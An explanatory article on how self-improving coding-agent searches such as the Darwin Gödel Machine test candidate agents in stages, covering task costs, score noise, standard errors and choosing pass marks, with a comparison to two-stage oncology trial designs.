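# Staged testing of candidates in self-improving coding-agent searches

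## How a coding agent is improved by search, and what testing costs

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model, along with tools such as a command line and a file editor, to read, write and run code. Given a bug report and a copy of a project's source code, it looks through the files, makes a change, runs some tests, and repeats these steps until it stops with a finished edit. The agent's own program is also source code, so an agent can edit it too. In 2025 several research groups built systems that do this. The agent rewrites part of itself, the new version attempts a set of programming tasks, and versions that do well become the basis for further rewriting. This process is an automated search through many possible designs, and most of the money spent on it goes to testing.

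### The agent and its harness

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffold" in many papers), supplies the prompts, runs the commands the model outputs, and controls when to retry and when to stop. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the harness into four parts: context management, which determines what information about the work so far the model receives; control logic, which limits the number of turns and breaks loops; the interface that turns the model's output into shell commands and file edits; and the checks that run before the agent can finish.

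The harness can greatly affect how many tasks an agent solves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) cites GPT-4, which solved 2.7% of the tasks in one benchmark with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one. These searches seek roughly this kind of improvement by changing the harness while the model's weights, the numbers set by training, stay fixed.

The changes are often mundane. Zhang, Hu and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI built the best-known of these systems, the Darwin Gödel Machine (*Darwin Gödel Machine*, 2025). Its starting agent had just two tools, and its editor could only show or overwrite a whole file. Later versions could view a range of lines and replace a particular string. One of them also checked its own patch before finishing and started again if the patch was empty or changed only test files, for up to three attempts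 in all.

Repairing a program does not change the agent that repairs it. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) insist on this distinction in their survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, because a successful repair is no evidence that the agent will do better on the next task. To show that a change to the agent improves it, someone has to run the changed agent on other tasks and compare its results with those of the earlier version.

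### One turn of the loop

The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive, a stored collection of the agents it has produced so far, each with its test score. At the start the archive holds one agent. Each turn then begins with the choice of a parent, the archived agent that will undergo modification. The choice is random but weighted. For an agent with score α (as a fraction) and n children that can still edit code, the weight is

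w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

The left-hand factor favours high scorers, and the right-hand one favours agents the search has explored little. An agent at 50% with no children has a weight of 0.5, and one at 20% with no children has a weight of about 0.05, so the better agent is about ten times as likely to become a parent. Once the better agent has nine working children, the two are about equally likely to be chosen if the other still has none. Every agent short of a perfect score has some chance of being chosen.

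Next, a separate model (OpenAI's o1, in the original experiments) diagnoses one of the parent's failures. It receives the parent's code, the log of the failed task, the patch the parent produced, the tests used to judge the patch, and their output. The model is instructed to propose one improvement to the agent's general coding ability, rather than a fix for that particular task, and to write it like a GitHub feature request. The parent then works on this request as an ordinary coding task, except that it edits its own repository. The result is a candidate, a new version of the agent that has yet to be tested.

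The candidate now attempts tasks from a benchmark. If it runs and can still edit code, it enters the archive with its score, even if that score is low. Otherwise, the search discards it. On the harder of the two benchmarks that Zhang and colleagues used, only 51.3% of the generated agents could do basic editing. Their run produced 80 candidates, and the best agent in the archive solved 50.0% of its test tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent.

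Zhang and colleagues argue for keeping weak agents because one may contain an idea that becomes useful several generations later. They tested this by running variants of the search. The search reached 23.0% when only the latest working agent was kept and 39.7% when the top scorer was always the parent, compared with 50.0% for the full search. These results are consistent with their argument, but they report repeat runs only for their cheaper benchmark, so it is hard to say how much of the difference between 39.7% and 50.0% is luck.

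The top-scorer variant copies a simpler design from *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025). That system also stores every version, but the best agent so far always makes the next edit. Agents are ranked by a weighted average in which benchmark score counts for half, and running cost and speed for a quarter each. Over 15 iterations, the agent's score on 50 tasks from real repositories rose from 17% to 53%.

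### Test scores in place of proofs

These systems take their names from the Gödel machine, a much stricter proposal. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that looks for rewrites, but only after it has found a mathematical proof that the rewrite will bring more utility than leaving the code alone. Such a machine does not need a benchmark, but it must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove, either at all or in the time it has.

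Requiring a proof that a change will help rules out nearly every change to an agent built around a language model. Whether a new code-search tool helps, for example, depends on the tasks and on how the model's training prepared it to use such a tool. Nobody knows how to derive that from axioms, so Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with a test score.

A test score offers less certainty than Schmidhuber's proof, and it also covers less. The proof concerns the machine's whole future, including later rewrites, whereas the score concerns a set of programming tasks on one occasion. Zhang and colleagues openly assume that an agent that scores better on coding tasks should also be better at improving itself, since self-modification is itself a coding job. This is plausible, but Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) challenge it in *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, where they write that an agent's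 own success rate is a poor predictor of what its descendants achieve. Their search picks parents by the pooled record of a whole family line, but that record still consists of test results, and every new candidate needs tests of its own.

### The two benchmarks

Most of the work discussed here draws its tests from SWE-bench Verified or Polyglot.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each is based on a GitHub issue that a developer later fixed. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to edit the code to resolve the issue. It solves the task only if the edited code passes every test in two groups, neither of which the agent sees. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second group already pass on the old code and are there to catch edits that break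 something else. OpenAI reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench and rejected 68.3% of them, mostly for vague descriptions or unfair tests. The 500 tasks were chosen from the remainder.

Polyglot is smaller than SWE-bench and cheaper to run. The developer of the open-source coding tool Aider started with 697 practice exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from the teaching site Exercism, and kept the 225 that at most three of seven language models had solved (Aider, 2024). An exercise usually requires writing one file from scratch, while a SWE-bench task may require edits to several. As in SWE-bench, a solution is correct if it passes the tests. Aider's public leaderboard gives models a second attempt after showing them the test results, but Zhang and colleagues allow only one attempt and don't show the results.

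On both benchmarks, a task run is one attempt by one agent at one task. Each run succeeds or fails, and an agent's score is the share of tasks it solves.

SWE-bench Verified no longer measures the strongest models well. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models often failed, and finds serious defects in 59.4% of them. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed had seen some of the problems or solutions in training. It has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead. Training exposure probably distorts a search less than a leaderboard, because parent and candidate use the same model and so have memorized the same answers. But if a task's tests are so broken that no correct solution can pass, every candidate that attempts it costs money and yields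 no information.

### What a test costs

Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running an agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks at about $350, or $5.83 per task. Sixty Polyglot tasks cost them about $5, or roughly eight cents each. Part of the difference comes from the models, since the SWE-bench figure is for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Polyglot figure is for the cheaper o3-mini. A full run of their search on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Robeyns and colleagues spent about $7,000 on their 15 iterations.

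*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) gives the clearest breakdown of how much of a search's cost comes from testing. Its system, SIFT, is designed to ration tests. Writing one candidate cost $0.12 and took 0.19 hours of processor time, while testing one on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours. Testing a candidate therefore cost fifty times as much as writing it.

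Testing a candidate costs more than writing it because the agent does one coding job to write the candidate and 50 more to test it on 50 tasks. In SIFT, 50 task runs cost $6.00, or $0.12 each, the same as writing the candidate. The exact match is partly a coincidence, since different models did the two kinds of work. But even if prices change, the cost of testing should be very roughly the cost of writing multiplied by the number of tasks in the test.

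These searches now cost far less, but testing still accounts for much the same share of the total. Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with a recent low-cost model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The search took 810 task runs and cost $45. A search of nearly the same size with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, cost $125. Ren and colleagues' own search, which tests no candidate on any task, cost $8 with DeepSeek. From the rates they report, the $8 paid for about 80 attempts at self-modification and the $45 for about 25. If writing a candidate costs ten cents in both systems, writing accounts for around $2.50 of the $45, and testing for nearly all the rest.

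With prices this unstable, it makes sense to count task runs instead of dollars. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) does this, allowing every search on Polyglot 9,280 task runs. One of the methods it compares uses them to test the starting agent and 144 candidates on 64 tasks each.

Testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N task runs. If Zhang and colleagues had tested all 80 of their candidates on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, they would have needed 40,000 task runs. At $5.83 each, those runs would have cost about $233,000, more than ten times the cost of their whole search. Even testing every candidate on only 60 tasks would have cost about $28,000.

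Turned around, the same sum shows what a fixed budget can buy. If the entire $22,000 went on testing at that price, it would pay for about 3,770 task runs, which a search could divide up in very different ways:

| Tasks per candidate | Candidates the budget covers | Change in score from one task |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 377 | 10 points |
| 60 | 62 | 1.7 points |
| 200 | 18 | 0.5 points |
| 500 | 7 | 0.2 points |

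In the bottom row, seven candidates get a reliable score, but at the breakage rate Zhang and colleagues found, about half of them would be unable to edit code at all. A search that short is unlikely to find much. In the top row, many more candidates are tested, but their scores barely distinguish them. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on a ten-task test will typically be off by about 16 points. The problem remains at 50 tasks. In Robeyns and colleagues' experiment, the score on 50 SWE-bench tasks went from 44% to 27% to 53% over three successive versions of the agent, and one cannot tell from those numbers alone how much of the drop to 27% came from a bad edit and how much from chance.

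Fu and colleagues call this a "poor signal-to-cost trade-off" and regard it as the main bottleneck in self-improvement. The usual response is to use more than one of the test sizes in the table. Zhang and colleagues used staged evaluation, in which every candidate takes a small test and only those that do well take larger ones. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) adopts a version of it, also because running every agent on the full benchmarks is expensive.

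## The three-stage test in the Darwin Gödel Machine and its variants

Zhang and colleagues set up the stages of the Darwin Gödel Machine differently on the two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, every candidate first attempts the same ten tasks, which show whether it can still edit a codebase. If it can, it attempts 50 more. A candidate that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two of the archive attempts another 140, so its score is based on 200 tasks.

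During the search, testing on Polyglot has only two stages. Each candidate attempts ten tasks, and one that solves over 40% of them moves on to a set of 50. After the search, Zhang and colleagues ran the starting agent and the best agent on all 225 tasks.

The pass mark, the score a candidate needs to reach the next stage, is therefore 25 solved tasks out of 60 on SWE-bench and 5 out of 10 on Polyglot. Zhang and colleagues call the 40% figure a heuristic based on the noise in preliminary runs. It is twice the starting agent's score on SWE-bench and nearly three times its score on Polyglot, so a search must make considerable progress before any candidate is likely to reach the larger test.

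The ten-task check on SWE-bench has no published pass mark of this kind. A candidate only has to run and still be able to edit code. By that description, an agent that wrote a wrong patch for all ten tasks would stay in the archive.

### What each stage decides

The ten tasks are meant to catch broken agents. An agent that has left a bug in its own editing tool will fail nearly every task, so a few tasks are enough to detect the problem, especially if one checks whether the agent made any edits.

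The next 50 tasks are for ranking the agents that still work, which is harder because the differences between them are much smaller. If an agent can solve half of all such tasks, its score on 60 of them will typically be off by about 6.5 percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a 20% agent from a 45% agent, but not to reliably rank a 45% agent against a 50% agent.

With 200 tasks, the typical error falls to about 3.5 points. Only the leading agents get this much testing. This is reasonable because the top agent's score is likely to be the one the researchers publish, while it hardly matters whether a mediocre agent's true score is 22% or 26%.

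Only the ten-task check removes agents from the search. A working agent that scores below 40% gets no more tests, but it stays in the archive and may still become a parent. Wrongly failing a good agent at the ten-task check is therefore a much more serious mistake than failing to promote one, because the search can't return to the removed agent later.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate why they want low scorers to survive with the ancestry of their best SWE-bench agent, which includes two versions, from iterations 4 and 56, that scored lower than their parents. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded both. It is less clear that these versions were worse, since a drop of a few points on 60 tasks could easily be chance. If it was, the archive was still useful because it kept good agents whose measured scores were too low.

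### From test score to parent

An agent's score sets the odds that the search will modify it again. The weight formula given earlier, an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 50%, gives an agent with no working children these values:

| Score | Weight | Effect of ten more points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.018 | × 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.047 | × 2.5 |
| 30% | 0.119 | × 2.3 |
| 40% | 0.269 | × 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.500 | × 1.5 |
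| 60% | 0.731 | × 1.2 |

An agent scoring 50% has nearly twice the weight of one scoring 40%. The same ten-point gap makes a larger relative difference at lower scores, which are typical of a search's early generations.

The formula does not account for the number of tasks used to calculate a score. In a ten-task test, each task is worth ten percentage points, so one lucky solution can double an agent's chance of becoming a parent. For an agent scoring 40%, one extra solution increases the weight by about 13% if the score is based on 60 tasks, and by about 4% if it is based on 200.

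On SWE-bench this does limited harm, because every working agent takes at least 60 tasks. It is more of a problem on Polyglot, where agents that solve four or fewer of the first ten tasks never take a larger test. Suppose an agent's recorded score is the share of tasks it solved in the largest test it has taken. An agent that solves four out of ten then scores 40%, above the 38.0% that the run's best agent scored on 50 tasks. An agent that solves five out of ten and then only seven out of 50 drops to 14%. Its weight is then about a tenth of what it would have been if it had solved only four of the first ten tasks and not taken the larger test.

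The same thing can happen on SWE-bench in a milder form. An agent might solve 30 of its first 60 tasks, be promoted, and then solve 56 of the next 140. Its overall score would fall from 50% to 43%, and its weight from 0.50 to 0.33. Another agent that solved 29 of 60 and missed promotion would keep a weight of 0.46, so the search would give more weight to the agent it had tested less.

An agent's weight falls as it gains working children, which limits how long such errors last. The first working child halves the weight, so an agent that scored 50% by luck drops to 0.25, slightly below the weight of a 40% agent with no working children. The child inherits its parent's code but is scored separately, so overrating one agent probably wastes a candidate or two before that agent loses its advantage in selection.

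The successor system in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) handles scores from small tests differently. It extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that an agent can also rewrite the procedure that proposes changes, which had been fixed. In the main experiments, the agent cannot change how parents are chosen. According to the HyperAgents documentation page *Evolution loop*, some agents have taken only the small test when the program chooses a parent. The program first multiplies their scores by a fraction that depends on the domain, to make them comparable with scores from the full test.

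If that fraction is the small test's share of all the tasks, the adjustment amounts to counting every untried task as a failure. A score of four out of ten would become four out of 60, or 6.7%. This surely underestimates what the agent can do, but it stops a barely tested agent from outranking a well-tested one, which may matter more when choosing parents.

The same page gives a different weight formula as the default. The midpoint is the average of the three best scores so far instead of a fixed 50%, so it rises as the agents improve. The penalty for having children is also much gentler at first. An agent with c children has its weight multiplied by e^(−(c/8)³), which is still 0.88 after four children and falls to 0.37 after eight. If an agent's score is ten points too high and this puts it at the midpoint, it needs seven children before its weight drops below that of an equally good, childless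 agent with an accurate score, compared with one child under the original formula. The gentler penalty therefore lets a search put more work into a promising agent, but more of that work is wasted if the agent's score was luck.

### How much testing the stages save

In the SWE-bench run, 41 of the 80 candidates (51.3%) could still do basic editing. All 80 took the ten-task check, and those 41 took 50 more tasks:

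80 × 10 + 41 × 50 = 2,850 task runs

Each promotion adds 140. Giving all 80 candidates the full 200 tasks would have taken 16,000.

The cost of the search gives a rough idea of how many promotions there were. At the price per task run quoted earlier, 2,850 runs cost about $16,600 of the roughly $22,000 total. The remaining $5,400 or so would pay for six promotions, or nine if broken agents crash early and cost almost nothing. Ten promotions would bring the search to 4,250 task runs, about a quarter of the 16,000.

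The ten-task check accounts for more than half of the saving. If all 41 working agents had gone on to 200 tasks, the total would have been 8,590 task runs, so catching the broken agents early saves 7,410. Reserving the last 140 tasks for the leaders saves at most another 5,740.

The saving from the ten-task check depends on how often candidates break. If a better model broke only one candidate in ten, 72 of the 80 would go on to the next 50 tasks, and the total before promotions would rise to 4,400 tasks. Giving all 80 candidates 60 tasks without the check would take 4,800. The check would then save only 400 tasks, but it would add little work, because a working agent's first ten tasks count towards its 60.

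Ten tasks may also be more than the check needs. The 39 broken agents used 390 task runs. SIFT, the search that Fu and colleagues built to ration tests, uses a four-task check, which would take 156 runs for 39 broken agents. HyperAgents starts with a check that needs even less computation. It tries to import the new agent's code and runs no tasks if the import fails. A small test follows because an agent can load properly and still do nothing useful.

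All the searches produced 80 candidates, but because testing was staged, they did not all receive the same amount of it. Zhang and colleagues ran a variant in which the starting agent writes every modification, so improved agents never improve others. In that search, and in the one described earlier that keeps only the latest working agent, just 26 of the 80 candidates could edit code. Under the same stages, that means 2,100 task runs before promotions for each variant. Each cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full search.

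Zhang and colleagues answer that a method that keeps improving is worth more than a cheaper one that stalls. They report that the variant with a fixed modifier made most of its gains early, which suggests that extra money would not have helped it much. Running that variant until it had also cost $22,000 would be a better test.

### The 2025 results

Zhang and colleagues used models that are now well out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) wrote the modifications in both the SWE-bench and Polyglot experiments. The agents being tested used the same model on SWE-bench and o3-mini on Polyglot. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been deprecated by the time Fu and colleagues ran their comparison, and they used GPT-5-mini instead.

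The agent's score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, matching the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced. Closed commercial systems scored higher. Both of the agent's scores come from the tasks that the search used.

On Polyglot, the starting agent solved 14.0% of the 50 tasks used in the search (7 tasks), and the best agent solved 38.0% (19 tasks). When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents on all 225 tasks, the scores were 14.2% and 30.7%, so the gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5. The full benchmark includes the 50 search tasks, so even this test is not fully independent of the search. If the best agent solved 19 of those 50 again, it solved 50 of the other 175, or 28.6%, which is still twice the starting agent's score.

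Three runs of the search on Polyglot reached an average of 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the search evidently doesn't depend on one lucky discovery. The similar scores are weaker evidence that the agents are equally good, because a search that picks the highest of many noisy scores can reach similar top scores each time even when the agents aren't.

The weaker variants trailed on both benchmarks:

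| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent writes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent is kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The 23.0% score in the SWE-bench column is exactly 46 out of 200. It is impossible on 60 tasks, where 13 solutions make 21.7% and 14 make 23.3%. An agent that weak is very unlikely to have passed the 40% mark, so Zhang and colleagues seem to have given it the 200-task test anyway for the sake of comparison. That was the right choice, because otherwise the table would have compared a 200-task score with a 60-task one.

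### How other systems stage their tests

Later searches have kept the general idea of staged testing but changed nearly every number. In *Group-Evolving Agents*, two parents at a time pool their test logs before each rewrites itself. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, is less closely related because it uses language models to improve programs for mathematical and engineering problems, and those programs are not themselves coding agents.

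| System | Opening check | Main test | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, SWE-bench | 10 tasks; must be able to edit code | 50 more | 140 more, if over 40% on the 60 and in the archive's top two |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, Polyglot | 10 tasks | 50, if over 40% on the 10 | All 225, after the search |
| Hyperagents, most domains | Code must load; then a small set, with a score above zero | Whole dataset | None |
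| *Group-Evolving Agents*, SWE-bench | 10 tasks; out if it cannot compile or solves none | 50 | All 500, for the top two |
| *Group-Evolving Agents*, Polyglot | 10 tasks, the only ones the search uses | 50 unseen tasks, if over 40% on the 10 | None |
| SIFT, Polyglot | 4 tasks | The same 50 for every agent | All 225, after the search |
| AlphaEvolve | Small-scale run to catch faulty programs | Tests chosen by the user | Harder tests, if every earlier result was promising |

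AlphaEvolve is the only one of these systems whose later tests are harder by design. In the others, a later test mainly adds more tasks to estimate the same ability more precisely. Novikov and colleagues let the user arrange the tests by difficulty, so a program that does badly on an easy case never reaches one that needs much more computing. This can save a lot of computing when a single evaluation may take around 100 hours of it. The method works best if failure on easy cases reliably predicts failure on hard ones, which is plausible for, say, a search algorithm on problems of growing size. But a coding agent may fail a simple task by misreading the request and then solve a harder one, so ordering tests strictly by difficulty would probably discard some good agents.

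Many of AlphaEvolve's problems also have scores that don't depend on chance. If the task is to construct the largest possible graph with some property, the evaluator checks the property and returns the size of the graph. Retesting the same graph gives the same score, and using a larger sample of tasks would add no information. On SWE-bench, both the choice of tasks and the model's randomness affect the score.

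SIFT writes new candidates and tests old ones in parallel, so an agent can become a parent before its own 50-task result is in. Until then, a candidate that has passed the four-task check is given its parent's score, which SIFT combines with a language model's assessment of the code. The parent's score is a reasonable first guess because most single changes don't alter an agent's ability very much. But if the parent scored too high by luck, the child's provisional score will be too high as well. The Darwin Gödel Machine avoids this by testing each new agent before giving it a score.

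*Group-Evolving Agents* stays closest to the original, but its opening check on SWE-bench is stricter because a candidate must solve at least one of the ten tasks, not just be able to edit code. This rule is simpler to apply, but a working agent can now fail through bad luck. Parent selection is also stricter. The search multiplies each agent's score by the square root of its novelty, which measures how much its set of solved tasks differs from those of the most similar agents, and picks the two agents with the highest results. If two agents are equally novel, the one that solves one more task always ranks higher, whereas in the Darwin Gödel Machine it would only be more likely to be chosen.

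On Polyglot, the search uses only ten tasks, and the 50-task test now measures the result on unseen tasks. This separates search from measurement more cleanly than in the Darwin Gödel Machine, but the reported score of 88.3% probably includes the ten search tasks, because it matches 53 solutions out of 60 and no whole number out of 50. The effect is small, since even if the agent solved all ten, it must have solved 43 of the other 50, or 86%.

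A similar problem affects the SWE-bench comparison, where it matters more. The best agent scored 71.0%, against 56.7% for a rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine with the same newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 71.0% corresponds to 355 solutions out of 500, but the 56.7% corresponds to 34 out of 60 and to no whole number out of 500, so the two scores appear to come from tests of different sizes. A gap of 14 points is more than chance usually produces on 60 tasks, but some of it may come from differences between the two sets of tasks.

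The paper also notes that even its fifth-best agent, at 58.3%, beats the best agent from the rerun. Both scores are consistent with a 60-task test on which the fifth-best agent solved 35 tasks and the rerun's best agent solved 34.

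## Setting the size and pass mark of each stage

Two agents that solve 35 and 34 of 60 tasks are effectively tied. The gap needed to tell two agents apart depends mainly on the number of tasks and is easy to calculate before a search begins.

### The standard error of a score

Suppose an agent would solve a fraction p of all the tasks of some kind if it could attempt every one. Call this its true rate. A single task run then counts as 1 with probability p and as 0 with probability 1 − p. The average is p, and the variance (the average squared distance from that average) is

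p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of tasks solved in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². Its square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives the middle column below for an agent with a true rate of 40%. The right-hand column shows the chance that a 45% agent scores higher than a 40% agent when each attempts its own random set of tasks.

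| Tasks | Standard error of a 40% agent | Chance that a 45% agent scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.5 points | 50% |
| 50 | 6.9 points | 66% |
| 60 | 6.3 points | 68% |
| 200 | 3.5 points | 83% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 94% |

On ten tasks, the better agent scores higher half the time, the worse one scores higher about a third of the time, and the rest are ties. The standard error of a measured pass rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate and n is the number of tasks, so halving the error takes four times as many tasks. The true rate matters much less, since p(1 − p) only varies between 0.21 and 0.25 for rates from 30% to 70%.

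### Which tasks, and which attempt

The standard error has two sources. The tasks drawn may be easier or harder than average for the agent, and the agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Miller (2024) separates the two in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. If x is the agent's chance of solving a particular task and p is the average of x across tasks, the variance of a single pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p). This equals the variance of x across tasks plus the average of x(1 − x). In Miller's example, x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the draw of tasks contributes 1/12 and the attempts contribute 1/6, for a total variance of 1/4.

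Running the same agent repeatedly on the same tasks measures the luck of the attempt alone. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each of twelve combinations of model, harness and sampling setting ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each combination's score had a standard deviation of between 0.7 and 1.8 points across its ten runs. One agent averaged 34.4% with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, while the formula gives it a total standard error of 2.1 points. The ratio of the squares of these two figures is about one half, so the luck of the attempt accounts for about half of the variance in that agent's score. For another agent, which averaged 63.5%, the share is about a quarter.

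Other measurements vary more. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) reports standard deviations between repeat runs of 0.87 points for one agent on 200 tasks and 4.00 points for another on 100 harder tasks. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, 113 of 980 tasks changed between pass and fail when the same model attempted them twice. If a task passes with probability x, its result changes between two attempts with probability 2x(1 − x). The variance of a single attempt is x(1 − x), half that probability, which averages about 0.058 per task here. On 60 such tasks, this would give the score a standard deviation of about three points.

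Setting the model's temperature to zero, so that it always picks its most probable next word, does not remove this variation. The *WatchPoint* runs already used that setting. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it lowered one agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%, while the standard deviation stayed at 1.0 point. Tiny numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a word, and an agent's later steps build on its earlier ones. In one pair of runs, the model's output was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words). The agent then searched one file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the second run solved the task.

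Repeated attempts reduce only the luck of the attempt, so with a fixed number of task runs, new tasks give a better estimate of the true rate. In Miller's example, the standard error is 6.5 points for 60 tasks attempted once and 7.5 for 30 tasks attempted twice. Repeats make more sense when there are no new tasks left, or when only those particular tasks matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compares the second case to a driving theory test with published questions. A search for a better coding agent is usually meant to improve performance on tasks outside the test, so luck in which tasks were chosen matters as well as luck in the attempts.

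The formula also assumes that tasks succeed or fail independently. In one *WatchPoint* project the score was 30% in one run and zero in the other, which suggests that tasks from the same project can fail together. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading benchmark with many questions per passage. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from only 12 projects, so the errors in the table are probably somewhat too small.

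### False passes and false rejections

The common method of adding about two standard errors on each side of a score assumes a bell curve and works badly for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this with simulated data. An agent that solves none of ten tasks has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its true rate were known exactly. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, runs from 0% to 28% in this case, and from 17% to 69% for an agent that solves four out of ten.

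For pass marks there is no need to approximate. The chance that an agent with true rate p solves exactly k of n tasks is

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tasks from n. Adding up the terms below the pass mark gives the chance of rejection. A false rejection is a good agent that falls below the mark, and a false pass is a weak one that reaches it.

*Group-Evolving Agents* removes a candidate if it solves none of its first ten SWE-bench tasks. An agent with a true solve rate of 20% fails all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 10.7%. The starting agent in that search scored 20%, so early on the rule would remove about one in nine candidates that are as good as their parent. Once agents reach 40%, the rule removes only 0.6% of them. With four tasks instead of ten, it would remove 41% of agents with a 20% solve rate.

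Zhang and colleagues used a pass mark of more than 40% on ten Polyglot tasks, which means an agent must solve at least five. This mark rejects 37.7% of agents with a true rate of 50% and passes 15.0% of those with a true rate of 30%. The best agent in their Polyglot run solved 30.7% of the full benchmark. If the ten tasks were typical, an agent that good had about a one-in-six chance of reaching the 50-task test, so the search may well have produced similarly good agents that never reached it.

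The same 40% mark is more accurate on 60 tasks, where it requires 25 solutions:

| True rate | Passes | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| 40% | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| 45% | 74.1% | 25.9% |

Even here, the mark rejects a quarter of the agents that are five points above it.

These percentages are averages over all possible sets of tasks, but a search that gives every candidate the same ten tasks uses only one set. If those ten happen to be hard, the pass mark is too strict for every candidate, and generating more candidates does not correct it.

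### Where to put the mark

A low early pass mark reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting a good agent, which may then be lost for good. A weak agent that passes by mistake uses up only the next stage's tests, but a low mark lets many weak agents through, and those tests take more resources to run.

Suppose a search produces 200 candidates. Half are broken and solve nothing, 90 have a true solve rate of 30%, and ten have a true solve rate of 50%. All 200 take ten tasks, and those that pass take 50 more. The last column below divides the total number of task attempts in both stages by the number of 50% candidates that pass the first stage.

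| Solutions needed out of 10 | 50% agents rejected | 30% agents passed | Task runs per 50% agent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 688 |
| 2 | 1.1% | 85.1% | 639 |
| 3 | 5.5% | 61.7% | 555 |
| 4 | 17.2% | 35.0% | 482 |
| 5 | 37.7% | 15.0% | 480 |
| 6 | 62.3% | 4.7% | 637 |

Pass marks of four and five require the same amount of testing per good agent kept, but a mark of four keeps 8.3 of the ten good agents instead of 6.2, so there is little reason to choose five here. A mark of three keeps 9.5 but requires about 15% more testing per good agent kept.

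Whether a lower pass mark is worth the extra testing depends on what limits the search. If good candidates are interchangeable and writing another takes about as much compute as one task run, losing a few and generating more uses less compute. But if the search builds each agent on earlier ones, a good candidate may contain an idea that doesn't turn up again, so the lower mark is better. The lower mark is also better when time is the limit, as it can be in a search that takes weeks.

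Cancer researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. In an early drug trial, they treat a small group of patients first and recruit more only if enough tumours shrink. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal, minimax and admissible two-stage design for phase II oncology clinical trials*, describe the standard method, which Simon published in 1989. The researchers choose a response rate that would make the drug uninteresting and a higher one that would make it worth pursuing. They also limit the chances of pursuing an uninteresting drug and of rejecting a worthwhile one. A program then searches for stage sizes and pass marks that meet these limits. One version of the method minimises the expected number of patients when the drug is useless, and another minimises the largest number the trial could need.

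To distinguish a drug with a 5% response rate from one with a 25% rate, with limits of 5% on false passes and 10% on false rejections, a trial using the first version treats nine patients and stops if none respond. This rule stops 63% of trials of the drug with the 5% rate and 7.5% of trials of the drug with the 25% rate. It is almost the same as dropping an agent that solves none of ten tasks.

Minimising the expected number of patients for useless drugs can make the first stage reject too many good ones. *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs* (Kim and Schell, 2019) examined 31 pairs of response rates, with false rejections limited to 20% overall. In all but two, the design with the lowest expected number of patients rejected more than 10% of good drugs at the first stage. The modified designs capped that figure at 10% and required the first stage to include between a third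 and two thirds of the patients. For a drug with a 65% response rate, compared with an uninteresting 50%, first-stage false rejections fell from 14.3% to 9.8%, while the expected number of patients for a useless drug rose only from 43.7 to 45.4.

A 10% cap carries over well to agent searches, and in the example above it would give a pass mark of three. The rule about stage sizes is less suited to them, because drug trials have no real equivalent of a candidate that cannot edit a file.

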